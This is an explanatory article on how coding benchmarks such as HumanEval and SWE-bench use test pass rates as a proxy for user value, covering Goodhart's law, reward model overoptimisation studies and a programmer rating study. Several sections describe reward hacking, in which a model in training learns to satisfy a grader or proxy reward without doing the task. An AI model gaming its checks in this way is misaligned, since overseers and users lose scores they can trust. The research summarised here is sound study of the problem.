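# Functional correctness as a proxy for what users value in AI assistants: Goodhart's law and the limits of benchmark metrics

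## What coding benchmarks measure and what users want

AI coding assistants are programs that write or change software in response to requests in ordinary language. Researchers and companies compare them mainly by functional correctness, which is whether the code behaves as specified. In practice, this means whether it passes a given set of tests. The resulting score is a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for user value, which is what a person gains from the assistant's output, including effort saved, quality, trust and ease of maintenance. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to become less useful once people aim at it. The law is relevant here because AI companies compete openly on coding scores.

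Suppose a programmer asks for a function that counts the even and odd digits in a whole number. One assistant returns sixty lines of nested conditions with variables named a1 to a9. The code passes every test, but whoever has to change it next year will probably rewrite it from scratch. Another assistant returns five clear lines that fail on negative numbers because the code treats the minus sign as a digit. Wrapping the input in abs(), which removes the sign, fixes this. Scored on functional correctness, the first answer gets 1 and the second gets 0. The second answer is close to a real case. *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models* (Dibia, Fourney and colleagues, 2022) describes model-written counting code that failed its tests but that programmers still found useful, since a short absolute-value check fixed it.

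These tests are unit tests, small pieces of code that run another piece of code on a chosen input and compare the result with the expected one. For the digit counter, a test might run it on −12 and check that it reports one even digit and one odd. Because a computer can run unit tests by itself, they can be used to calculate what Dibia and colleagues call an offline metric, a score computed on a fixed dataset with no user present. Leaderboards use offline metrics because they are inexpensive, repeatable, and apply the same tests to every model. However, they don't measure what the programmer would have done with the code afterwards.

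### Why running the code replaced comparing the text

Until about 2021, researchers mostly scored generated code by its resemblance to a reference solution. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, counts the words and symbols that two texts share, and edit similarity counts the character changes that separate them. But programmers can write the same program in many ways, so a correct solution can score badly if, for example, it uses a single formula where the reference uses a loop. An incorrect solution can score almost perfectly if its only difference from the reference is a "<=" in place of a "<".

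Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, compared the BLEU scores of correct and incorrect programs written by Codex, the OpenAI model whose descendants powered GitHub Copilot. The scores overlapped heavily, and incorrect programs often scored higher than correct ones. They also argued for judging code by tests because human developers already do so, since a team usually wants new code to pass its tests before accepting it. That is true, but a team may still reject code that passes for other reasons.

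The same paper introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. The team wrote them by hand because Codex had trained on much of GitHub, the site where many software projects keep their code, and solutions to existing exercises were already there. Each problem consists of a function's name, inputs and description, and the model writes the body. The body counts as correct if it passes the problem's unit tests, which average 7.7 per problem. In one problem, the function must return the sum of the odd numbers in even positions of a list. For the list 5, 8, 7, 1, the answer is 12, because positions count from zero, which puts 5 and 7 in even positions. The largest Codex model solved this problem about 17% of the time.

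### How pass@k works

A language model can give a different program each time it runs, so a single attempt is weak evidence of its ability. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k generated programs passes all tests for a problem. Estimates based on only k programs vary a lot between trials, so Chen and colleagues generated a larger number n (200 in their experiments), counted the c programs that passed, and calculated the probability that a random draw of k from those n would include a passing one.

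Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k programs out of n. All these choices are equally likely. A draw fails only when every program in it comes from the n − c that failed, and there are C(n − c, k) such draws. The share of draws that fail is therefore C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), and the rest succeed:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

If fewer than k programs failed, every draw of k programs includes at least one that passed, so the estimate is 1. The benchmark score is the average of these estimates over all problems.

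With n = 10 samples, of which c = 3 pass, the formula gives a pass@1 of 1 − 7/10 = 0.30, the share that passed. For k = 5, 21 of the 252 possible draws contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92.

Chen and colleagues show that using the observed pass rate of 0.30 to calculate 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83 gives a biased estimate. The observed rate will sometimes be higher than the true rate p and sometimes lower, and because (1 − p)ᵏ curves upwards, these errors do not cancel. On average, the calculation overstates the chance that all k programs fail. The counting formula is unbiased because it averages over every group of k programs in the sample, and the programs in any such group, if independent, all fail with probability exactly (1 − p)ᵏ.

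For a user, the choice of k in pass@k matters more than the choice of estimator. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred, but somebody has to find the good attempt among the hundred. Chen and colleagues note that pass@k assumes a selector who already knows the tests, while a person using autocomplete has no tests and wants to see one suggestion. Pass@1 is therefore closer to everyday use. A version of Codex with extra training solved 77.5% of problems when the researchers used the tests to choose among a hundred programs, but 44.5% when they used the model's own confidence.

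### Grading changes to real projects

HumanEval problems are self-contained, unlike most programming work. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the *SWE-bench* benchmark from the history of 12 popular Python projects. They collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) and kept the accepted ones that resolved a reported issue, usually a bug report or a feature request, and also changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests before and after each change and dropped any task where no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

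The model receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and must produce a patch (a file of edits) without seeing the tests. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) describes the two groups of tests that the grader runs. The FAIL_TO_PASS tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The PASS_TO_PASS tests already pass on the old code and must still pass after the patch, so they catch damage to the rest of the project. The median task in the original benchmark has 51 PASS_TO_PASS tests. The score is the percentage of tasks on which every test passes.

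*Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) notes that this protocol treats a partial fix, a fix that breaks something else and a failure to submit any valid patch the same. The five-line digit counter would therefore get the same score as an empty file.

SWE-bench Verified applies the same rule to a screened set of tasks. OpenAI had 93 software developers check 1,699 of the original tasks for vague descriptions and for tests that would reject valid solutions. Three developers reviewed each task, and a serious objection from any one of them was enough to remove it. The final set has 500 tasks. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that an experienced engineer could finish around 90% of them in under an hour, and that nearly half come from a single project, the web framework Django.

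During a run, the model works alone and can't ask what the person who wrote the issue meant. *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by the research group Epoch AI, describes a set-up in which the model runs a command or edits a file, reads the result and tries again, up to a fixed limit on text. Epoch AI cuts off the network and deletes the project's later history, where the model could otherwise look up the human solution.

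*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 larger tasks from 41 projects, 18 of them private codebases belonging to start-ups. There are 731 public tasks, 858 kept hidden as a check on overfitting, and 276 in a commercial set with published results but private code. The reference solutions change an average of 107 lines across about four files, against 33 lines and fewer than two files in the original SWE-bench. Grading again requires both groups of tests to pass, after human reviewers have removed tests that are irrelevant or too broad. So that models don't fail over unstated details, each task comes with a list of requirements and, where relevant, the names of the functions and classes that the tests expect. This is fairer to the model but makes the tasks less like ordinary requests, which seldom include such a list. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their main results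 measure how well models carry out a detailed specification, not how well they resolve ambiguity.

Neither successor lasted long as a measure. Pass rates on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. During 2026, OpenAI withdrew its support from Verified and then from Pro because of faulty tasks. Newer benchmarks have replaced them, and the coding index on Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* page now combines three others. Some designers have also dropped the all-or-nothing rule. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) awards partial credit on 100 expert-written tasks but adds conditions that a patch must meet, intended to reflect what a maintainer (a person who decides which changes enter a project) would reject.

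### What users value in an assistant's code

Tests address accuracy, but users also care about effort, the time and attention they spend reading the output and turning it into something usable. Dibia and colleagues asked programmers about accuracy and effort separately, and also asked how useful the code would be as a starting point. They point out that code that works may still be hard to read or maintain, or may contain vulnerabilities. Readability matters when a colleague reviews the code, and maintainability matters for the life of the project. Security is especially hard to test because attackers look for inputs that nobody thought to try.

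Other dimensions concern the person more than the code. Control is the user's say over what changes. An assistant that fixes a bug and also reorganises three other files has made a decision that belonged to the user. Trust is the willingness to rely on output without rechecking all of it, and satisfaction is how people feel about working this way. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports that, among more than 49,000 developers surveyed, use of AI tools was rising while trust in their output fell. The most common frustration, shared by 66% according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping*, was with answers that are "almost right, but not quite." Such an answer gets zero on SWE-bench, but it may be very useful to its user or waste an afternoon, depending on how hard the mistake is to find.

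Software engineers debated how to measure developers' work long before they had coding models to evaluate. Managers have long wanted one number for a developer's productivity, such as lines of code or completed changes, and in 2021 a group of researchers proposed the SPACE framework as an alternative. SPACE stands for satisfaction and well-being; performance (the outcome of the work); activity (a count of outputs); communication and collaboration; and efficiency and flow (the ability to make progress without interruption or delay). GitHub's *Measuring enterprise developer productivity* (2021) advises teams to use at least three of the five dimensions and to draw no conclusion from any single measure.

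In the framework, functional correctness falls under performance but covers only part of it, since code can meet its specification and still not benefit the customer. Counts of generated code fall under activity, where a high figure may reflect good tools or a lot of rework. The framework describes people and teams, so applying it to an assistant takes some care. Satisfaction and flow exist only when somebody is working with the assistant, whereas a pass rate can be calculated for the model alone.

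### Who relies on the scores

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) describes SWE-bench Verified scores as a regular feature of launch posts, sales decks and executive briefings. It also cites a survey of 100 chief information officers which found that outside benchmarks had become a routine part of choosing a model. AI companies also use the scores to assess their own models. OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified one of several evaluations in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking severe risks, as an indicator of how far a model could act on its own. A misleading score can therefore distort safety judgements as well as purchasing decisions.

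For *More than Marketing?* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in research, product development and policy about AI benchmarks in general. All three groups used scores to compare models. In research, a better score could be decisive, and one interviewee said that a paper that fails to beat the benchmark will not get published. Product teams could reject a model for a poor score, but a good score was not enough to get it released. One software developer had never seen anyone make a critical decision based on a benchmark. Another engineer compared a score to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but poor for comparing two people's health.

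These accounts conflict less than they seem to, since people can routinely consult a score without letting it decide the matter. But the interviews all took place in the United States in September 2024, and some participants were recruited through personal recommendation. The evidence is thinnest on regulators, since only three of the 19 participants worked in policy. One of them explained that relative scores fall short because policymakers need to know what a system can do in absolute terms, not just whether it beats last year's model. Participants in every group wanted human evaluation alongside automatic evaluation, though many said the cost of human evaluation held them back.

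### Why code is a favourable case

Despite these limits, code is one of the easier things an assistant produces to grade. Jimenez and colleagues chose programming because the tasks are hard for models but the answers are easy to check with unit tests. Unit tests can't check a condolence letter or a meeting summary. Chen and colleagues contrasted code with ordinary prose, which researchers have to score by rules of thumb or by asking people.

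A coding benchmark can at least run the program that the user would run. Where there is nothing to run, evaluators either pay people to judge the answers or use a more distant proxy. For GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, domain experts write the tasks and trained reviewers grade each answer as a whole. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls this approach resource-intensive. Multiple-choice medical questions are a cheaper but more distant proxy. A researcher whom Hardy and colleagues interviewed had found that models' scores on such questions were a poor guide to how they did in clinical settings.

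## Theory: why a measure parts from its goal when it is optimised

A proxy can track its goal well for years and then stop because people start trying to raise it. Charles Goodhart made this point in 1975 in a paper on British monetary policy. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, recount that several central banks had set targets for monetary measures that had a stable relationship to inflation. In most cases the relationship then broke down. Goodhart concluded that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when someone puts pressure on it to control something.

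The better-known wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." appeared in a 1997 article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, trace the reformulation to Keith Hoskin, who published a year earlier, and credit Strathern with making it popular. Goodhart wrote that statistical relationships tend to collapse under pressure, while the later wording makes the stronger claim that every measure fails once it becomes a target. Whether that claim holds for coding scores depends on how they fail as measures.

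### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses the term "Goodhart effect" for cases where optimisation itself makes the statistical relationship between proxy and goal collapse. Optimisation can mean choosing the highest scorers from a set of candidates, or changing the candidates so that they score higher. The paper describes four mechanisms, which often occur together.

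Regressional Goodhart occurs when people use an imperfect score to pick a winner. Suppose a company trains twenty versions of a coding model, runs them all on HumanEval and releases the one with the highest pass rate. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so luck affects every score, and the winner was probably luckier than most. On new problems it will probably still beat the average version, but by a smaller margin. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this the most fundamental of the four effects because it occurs with every inexact metric.

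Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes a proxy beyond the range in which anyone has observed its link to the goal. Programs that handle some bad inputs are usually more reliable than programs that handle none, so the number of bad inputs a program survives is a reasonable proxy for reliability. But a model trained hard on that number may wrap every line in code that catches errors and ignores them. The program then never crashes, but it also reports no error when it loses a customer's order. The link may fail because it was a simplification that was accurate enough only in the ordinary range, or because the relationship itself changes at some point, as when the wind blows harder than a wind gauge can measure.

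Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises a proxy that correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of carrying an umbrella to make it rain. Software projects with many tests may have few bugs because careful teams write more tests and better code. A manager who tells an assistant to add five hundred trivial tests raises the test count without fixing any bugs.

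Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with its own aims. A vendor who knows that customers compare coding scores can train a model on problems that resemble the benchmark, which may raise the score far more than it helps the customers. Thomas and Uminsky describe the same problem with waiting-time targets for emergency departments in England in the 2000s. According to official figures, 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but only 69% of surveyed patients said they had been. Some hospitals had made patients queue in ambulances. A model in training can also be the adversary if it learns to satisfy the grader without doing the task (reward hacking).

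According to *Embedded Agency*, the mechanisms tend to appear in a rough order as optimisation gets stronger: regressional, causal, extremal, then adversarial. A benchmark that works well for comparing a few models may therefore fail once companies train against it.

### The metric as goal plus noise

The regressional case has a simple mathematical model. Let G be a program's value to its user and M its score, with

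M = G + noise

where the noise is independent of G. Suppose that G and the noise both follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If a program scores M = 4, what is its expected value? Since G and the noise have the same distribution, each contributes half of the total on average, so the expected G is 2. More generally, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula that, when both means are zero, reduces to

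expected G at score M = M × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(noise))

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If the noise had a variance of only 0.25, the expected G at M = 4 would be 3.2.

A program that scores 4 has an expected G of only 2, but one that scores 6 has an expected G of 3, so the higher score is still the better choice. In this model, stricter selection always raises the expected G, though by less than it raises the score. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) reports a simulation of best-of-N selection, in which a system generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. When the score had a correlation of 0.5 with the goal, choosing from 4,096 answers achieved 50.2% of the gain that a score perfectly correlated with the goal would have given, almost exactly the half that theory predicts.

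The buyer can avoid the disappointment by halving every score before forming expectations, but this leaves the ranking unchanged, so the buyer still chooses the same programs. A correction can do more if the noise has a recognisable pattern. In an example from *Embedded Agency*, the error is always either +10 or −10, while G has a variance of 1 and so is rarely more than 3 from its average. If that average is 0, a score of 11 almost certainly means a G of 1, and so does a score of −9.

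### When large errors are common

Very large errors in a measure are extremely rare when the errors are normally distributed, but merely uncommon when they follow a heavy-tailed distribution, such as a power law. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the severity of Goodhart's law depends on the tail of the error distribution.

In several of their cases, G lies between 0 and 1 while the noise has no upper limit. To score above 4, a worthless program (G = 0) needs noise greater than 4, while a perfect one (G = 1) needs noise greater than 3. The table gives the calculated ratio of their chances of doing so for three kinds of noise.

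| Noise | Score above 2 | Score above 4 | Score above 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 7 | 43 | about 300 million |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Power law, chance of exceeding x proportional to x^−2.5 | 5.7 | 2.1 | 1.14 |

With normal noise, a higher score is always stronger evidence of a good program. With exponential noise, the evidence eventually stops getting stronger, so the expected G levels off. With power-law noise, the expected G rises at first, then falls back towards the average for unselected programs, because nearly all the extreme scores result from huge errors. If G has a heavier tail than the noise, however, high scores come mostly from real value, and M remains an excellent guide to G.

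Researchers call these outcomes weak, strong or benign, but the definitions have changed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) look at the correlation between M and G among the top scorers. They call the effect weak if this correlation approaches zero and strong if it becomes negative. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) look mainly at the expected G as M increases. In their benign case, the correlation fades but the expected G still rises towards its maximum, as it does with normal noise. In the weak case, the expected G stays below its maximum however high M goes, and in the strong case it falls to its minimum. The power-law example is therefore strong by the 2024 definition but only weak by the 2025 one, because the expected G falls to its overall average, not its minimum.

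When code is scored by its pass rate, the score cannot exceed 100%, so it has no heavy tail. But the error, which is the difference between M and G, can still be large. A program that passes every test and then deletes the customer's database has a perfect M and a terrible G. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that the largest errors may be the worst outcomes. They call this speculative because their main theorems assume that noise and goal are independent, and here they clearly aren't. Dependence can make the problem much worse. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case where the least valuable items tend to have the largest errors, and the expected G falls to zero as M rises.

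El-Mhamdi and Hoang also criticise testing on fixed datasets, because an algorithm can change the behaviour of the people who use it. They simulated a system that recommends content and gradually shifts its user's tastes, and scored 100,000 versions with a metric that underestimated the shift. The metric had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal, but the version with the highest score achieved a goal value of 986, while the best available was 56,539. The simulation is deliberately simple, but a fixed coding test would also fail to measure changes in its users, such as programmers checking code less carefully as they come to trust the assistant.

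### Overoptimisation in language models

Gao and colleagues measured the effect in language models of the GPT-3 generation. Companies often train assistants with a reward model, which is trained on people's choices to predict which of two answers they will prefer. Checking the results against fresh human judgements at every stage would have been expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used these labels to train smaller proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked the score that the gold model gave its answers.

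They optimised in two ways. One was best-of-n selection, with the proxy doing the choosing. The other was reinforcement learning, in which training adjusts the model itself so that its answers earn more proxy reward. To measure how far either method had moved the model's answers from where they began, Gao and colleagues used KL divergence, which is zero when the probabilities of all answers are unchanged. They wrote d for its square root and found that these formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

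best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ by method and proxy. Roughly, α describes the early improvement and β the later damage. For best-of-n, the formula gives a parabola in which the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and the gain disappears at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and the gain disappears at about 2.7 times the peak distance. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to d = 0, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

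Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. However, this sixtyfold increase in n only raised d from about 2.4 to 3.2. Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. Penalising the model for moving away from its starting point had much the same effect as stopping training early, though this finding may depend on the training settings.

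Normally distributed noise alone cannot explain these curves, because it would never make the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, a proxy may learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better and keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. They also acknowledge that their gold standard was a model, so the experiment leaves out any mismatch between the labels people give and what they want.

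The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports the same kind of decline in methods that learn directly from preferences without a separate reward model. It also reports that retraining reward models on new human feedback slows the decline, but that each round helps less than the last. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) concludes that combining several reward models reduces overoptimisation but does not remove it.

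Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons to test how much the amount of preference data matters. In their theory, the possible gain grows roughly as the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Moving the model further than the data can support therefore brings no benefit and risks overoptimisation. In the experiments, the peak gold score followed the square root of the logarithm closely, but a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. Under either fit, the peak score rises slowly as data is added. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the square root of the logarithm by only about 40%.

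### How often the true reward falls

The decline is common in reinforcement learning but far from universal. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues trained agents on small artificial problems, such as finding a route across a grid, where they could calculate the true reward exactly. The agents were trained on proxy rewards that differed from the true one by varying amounts. Across 30,400 data points, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments.

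One explanation is geometric. Each possible behaviour can be represented as a point inside a many-sided solid, and each reward as a direction in which points earn more. Training moves the agent's point in the direction of the proxy reward. If the angle between this direction and that of the true reward is less than 90 degrees, both rewards rise at first. Eventually the point reaches a face of the solid and has to move along it, which still raises the proxy reward but may lower the true one. The smaller the angle between the two directions, the less likely this is.

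Karwowski and colleagues used this picture to calculate when training should stop, given a limit on how far apart the two directions could be. Their rule prevented the fall in every case, but it often stopped training too early and so gave up an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment.

Experiments with language models suggest that the kind of error in a grader matters more than the number of errors. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) describes training a small model on school mathematics problems. When the grader gave the wrong verdict at random 10% of the time, two training runs achieved 91% and 106% of the improvement that an exact grader produced. A grader that checked only the format of the answer produced about a third of that improvement, although 97% of answers ended up in the right format. Random mistakes largely cancel out over many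 examples, whereas a grader that rewards the wrong thing pushes training in the same direction every time. For coding, this suggests that an occasional flaky test may do less harm to training than a test suite that ignores security.

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training is robust to erroneous rewards, but it included no dedicated test for reward hacking. One of its models also collapsed, its average response shrinking from 808 tokens (words or pieces of words) to about one.

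### Construct validity

A proxy can also miss much of its goal without any optimisation. Social scientists study this problem as construct validity, the degree to which a score measures the concept it is meant to. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, explain that constructs are abstractions, such as socioeconomic status, that researchers cannot observe directly and must infer from things they can. This inference always involves assumptions. Many American school districts, for instance, measure teachers' effectiveness by changes in their students' test scores, which assumes that the scores capture everything that makes a teacher effective. Using a pass rate to measure user value involves a similar assumption about unit tests.

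Jacobs and Wallach use the same equation as the noise model, writing each measurement of a person's height as the true height plus an error. If the errors are random and unbiased, the average of many measurements approaches the true height. But people on dating websites tend to overstate their height, men more often and by more than women, so the average of thousands of these reports is precise but too high. Similarly, adding a thousand problems to HumanEval would make the pass rate more precise, but it wouldn't make it measure readability.

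*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) summarises the components of construct validity that Jacobs and Wallach describe. Pass rates have good face validity, meaning that the results look plausible. Their content validity is weaker, because it requires a measure to cover every relevant aspect of the construct, and tests usually don't measure upkeep or effort. Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same construct, such as programmers' ratings. Predictive validity is how well a measure forecasts relevant outcomes, such as whether a team keeps the code. Establishing these last two requires evidence from outside the benchmark.

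Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, studied how often benchmark designers address such questions. Following Raji and colleagues, they define a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. They started with 46,114 articles published up to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, screening by a language model to 522, and human review to 445. A team of 29 experts then answered a standard set of questions about each remaining article.

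Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that their benchmark was valid, even counting those that only noted that the tasks came from real work. To compare results, 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 13.0% used human ratings for at least part of the scoring. These figures are approximate because reviewers agreed only moderately on a sample of 46 articles coded by two people. They also describe language-model benchmarks in general, since only 5.7% of the benchmarks concerned code generation.

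### Telling a validity gap from a Goodhart effect

A validity gap is the part of the goal that a proxy does not measure, whether or not anyone optimises for the proxy, whereas a Goodhart effect arises only through optimisation. Unit tests do not measure readability, so unreadable code that passes every test shows a validity gap. If training on the tests made a model's code less readable than that of other models with the same score, that would be a Goodhart effect.

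A team can narrow a validity gap by measuring more of what users care about, whereas reducing a Goodhart effect requires limiting how much it optimises for the measure, for example by keeping tests secret, replacing them regularly or stopping training earlier. Measuring more may help with both problems, but any new measure can also become a target.

A study that finds a low correlation between pass rates and users' ratings therefore shows only a validity gap. Showing a Goodhart effect requires evidence that the link was stronger before optimisation, or that it is stronger for models under less optimisation pressure. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) provides such evidence from a task in which a model gives a decision and the reasons for it. An exact checker measured the true score of all the answers throughout, while training rewarded the model using a degraded version of that checker.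 After 150 training steps, the degraded checker gave a score of 0.940, but the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. When the same model was trained with the exact checker, the true score rose to an average of 0.871, so training itself did not cause the fall.

Outside the laboratory, the correlation between a measure and its goal can weaken for less worrying reasons, such as selection. Among the ten best models on a leaderboard, scores may be a poor guide to which is most useful, even if all ten are far better than the rest. This is the benign case, where the correlation fades among top scorers while the goal keeps improving.

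A measure can also part from its goal because models start to make different kinds of mistakes. Suppose a program succeeds only if it compiles (the computer can turn it into something runnable) and gives the right answers. As long as most failing programs don't compile, a compilation check separates good programs from bad ones quite well. Once nearly every program compiles, the check can't separate the remaining failures from the successes, even though it detects compilation as accurately as before.

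In *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) show mathematically how a checker can seem to get worse as the model it checks improves. They measured a checker's agreement with success as the chance that it ranks a random success above a random failure, counting ties as half. A perfect check of one requirement scores 1 − q/2, where q is the share of failures that meet this requirement but fail on something else. If q rises from 0.2 to 0.96, the score falls from 0.90 to 0.52, barely better than chance. In one experiment, a trained checker's score fell from 0.80 to 0.51 while the model's success rate more than tripled. When tested only on the kind of failure it was meant to catch, the checker still scored at least 0.94.

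## Rating studies: programmers judge code that passes or fails its tests

Researchers can check whether pass rates track user value by asking programmers how valuable they find generated code and comparing their answers with the test results. Dibia and colleagues did this in 2022 with professional software engineers and HumanEval problems. The engineers found nearly all the passing code useful, but they also found much of the failing code useful. For these short problems, test results therefore understated the value of the models' code.

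### A study of 46 professional programmers

The engineers all worked for one large technology company. Most (61%) had worked on a Python project in the past month, but 59% had never used an AI pair programmer such as GitHub Copilot. Forty-nine took part, and the researchers excluded three who rushed and judged correctness worse than chance. The other 46 gave 552 sets of ratings on 290 pieces of code, about two per piece. The code came from two sizes of CodeGen and three versions of Codex.

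For each of 12 problems, participants saw the description, the unit tests and two programs in random order. One program was written by a model, and the other was HumanEval's human-written reference solution. Participants first judged whether the two programs did the same thing, which served as a rating of the model's accuracy because the reference is correct. They were then told which program was the model's, and rated how useful it would be as a starting point and then how much effort they would need to turn it into a correct solution similar to the human one. All three ratings used five-point scales, and a 5 for effort meant no effort was needed.

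Dibia and colleagues chose the problems to study cases where tests and text similarity disagree. For the largest Codex model, the two measures agreed on 70% of HumanEval problems, so a random sample would have contained few disagreements. The researchers instead took about 20 problems where this model's code passed but looked unlike the reference, 20 where it failed but looked similar, and 20 where the two measures agreed. Disagreements therefore made up about two-thirds of the sample, compared with 30% of HumanEval. This was a sensible way to compare the metrics, but it means the study's percentages don't describe HumanEval as a whole, let alone everyday programming.

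### What the programmers valued

In the study, rated value had a Pearson correlation of 0.94 with rated effort (95% confidence interval 0.92 to 0.95) and 0.87 with rated accuracy (0.84 to 0.90). A correlation of 1 means two quantities rise together in a perfect straight line, and 0 means they have no straight-line relationship. Dibia and colleagues concluded that saving effort matters at least as much to programmers as accuracy.

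The offline metrics did less well. Passing the tests correlated with value at about 0.62, edit similarity at 0.48 and BLEU at 0.36. Edit similarity, which counts the changes needed to reach a reference solution, also correlated less with rated effort than passing the tests did (0.48 against 0.62), although it might be expected to track effort best. This is probably because working code needs no repair, however little it resembles the reference, and the sample deliberately included many such cases.

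A pass was strong evidence that code was useful, but a failure was fairly weak evidence that it wasn't. The averages don't show this difference. Only two (3%) of the 77 pieces of code that passed had a value rating below 3, the point labelled "somewhat useful", while 90 (42%) of the 213 that failed were rated 3 or higher.

The 42% figure depends heavily on the sample. Including extra failing code that resembled the reference probably raised it, while including small, weak models may have lowered it. But the conclusion that programmers can value failing code doesn't depend on the exact percentage.

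### Partial credit for near misses

Dibia and colleagues define edit similarity as

edit similarity = 1 − lev(generated, reference) / max(length of generated, length of reference)

where lev is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. The digit counter that fails on negative numbers lacks only abs(), which is five characters long. If the reference has 150 characters and the generated code is otherwise identical, the edit similarity is 1 − 5/150, or about 0.97. Code that takes a different approach from the reference still scores badly, but Dibia and colleagues expect this to be fairly rare, since programmers tend to write in conventional ways and models learn from their code.

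Edit similarity was most informative about code that had failed. Failing code with below-median similarity usually had low value ratings. When failing code had above-median similarity, its ratings were spread much more evenly across the scale. This led the researchers to try a combined metric:

combined = min(1, PASS + edit similarity)

PASS is 1 if the code passes every test and 0 otherwise. Passing code therefore gets full marks whatever it looks like, and failing code gets its edit similarity as partial credit.

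The combined metric had a correlation of 0.70 with rated value, compared with 0.61 or 0.62 for tests alone (the paper gives both figures). The paper describes this as a 14% stronger correlation, which is a relative gain; the absolute gain is 0.08 or 0.09. The share of the variation in ratings that a straight-line prediction would account for, which is the square of the correlation, rose from about 38% to 49%.

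A gain of this size can change which model looks better. Suppose model A passes 50 of 100 problems and its failures have an average edit similarity of 0.2, while model B passes only 45 but its failures average 0.7. The combined scores are

A: (50 × 1 + 50 × 0.2) / 100 = 0.60

B: (45 × 1 + 55 × 0.7) / 100 = 0.835

Model A has the higher pass rate, but model B scores clearly higher on the combined metric. B would stay ahead even if similarity counted for only a fifth as much, so the reversal doesn't depend on the exact amount of partial credit. It does depend on near misses having some value on average. The combined metric can never give a program less than zero, so a plausible wrong answer still gets credit even if it wastes a user's afternoon.

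Dibia and colleagues designed their combined metric after looking at how the ratings were distributed and then tested it on the same ratings, so its advantage may be smaller on new data. They call it a first attempt. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a review of automatic text evaluation, cites an earlier, unsuccessful attempt to find a satisfactory combination of metrics for generated code. Dibia and colleagues recommend their metric for choosing which model to release, but advise developers diagnosing a model's mistakes to look at tests and similarity separately.

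### How far to trust the ratings

Participants imagined using the code but never had to repair it, which can be harder than it looks. *Repair as Representational Work* (2026) describes a 2022 study in which 24 programmers used Copilot and struggled to understand, debug and repair its suggestions. The tool did not reliably improve their speed or success rate.

The reference solution probably made repairs look easier still. A participant comparing two digit counters could spot the missing abs() because the correct program was beside the faulty one. Somebody using an assistant at work has no correct program to compare against. This is the most serious problem for the 42% figure, because failing code is worth much less to a person who can't tell what is wrong with it.

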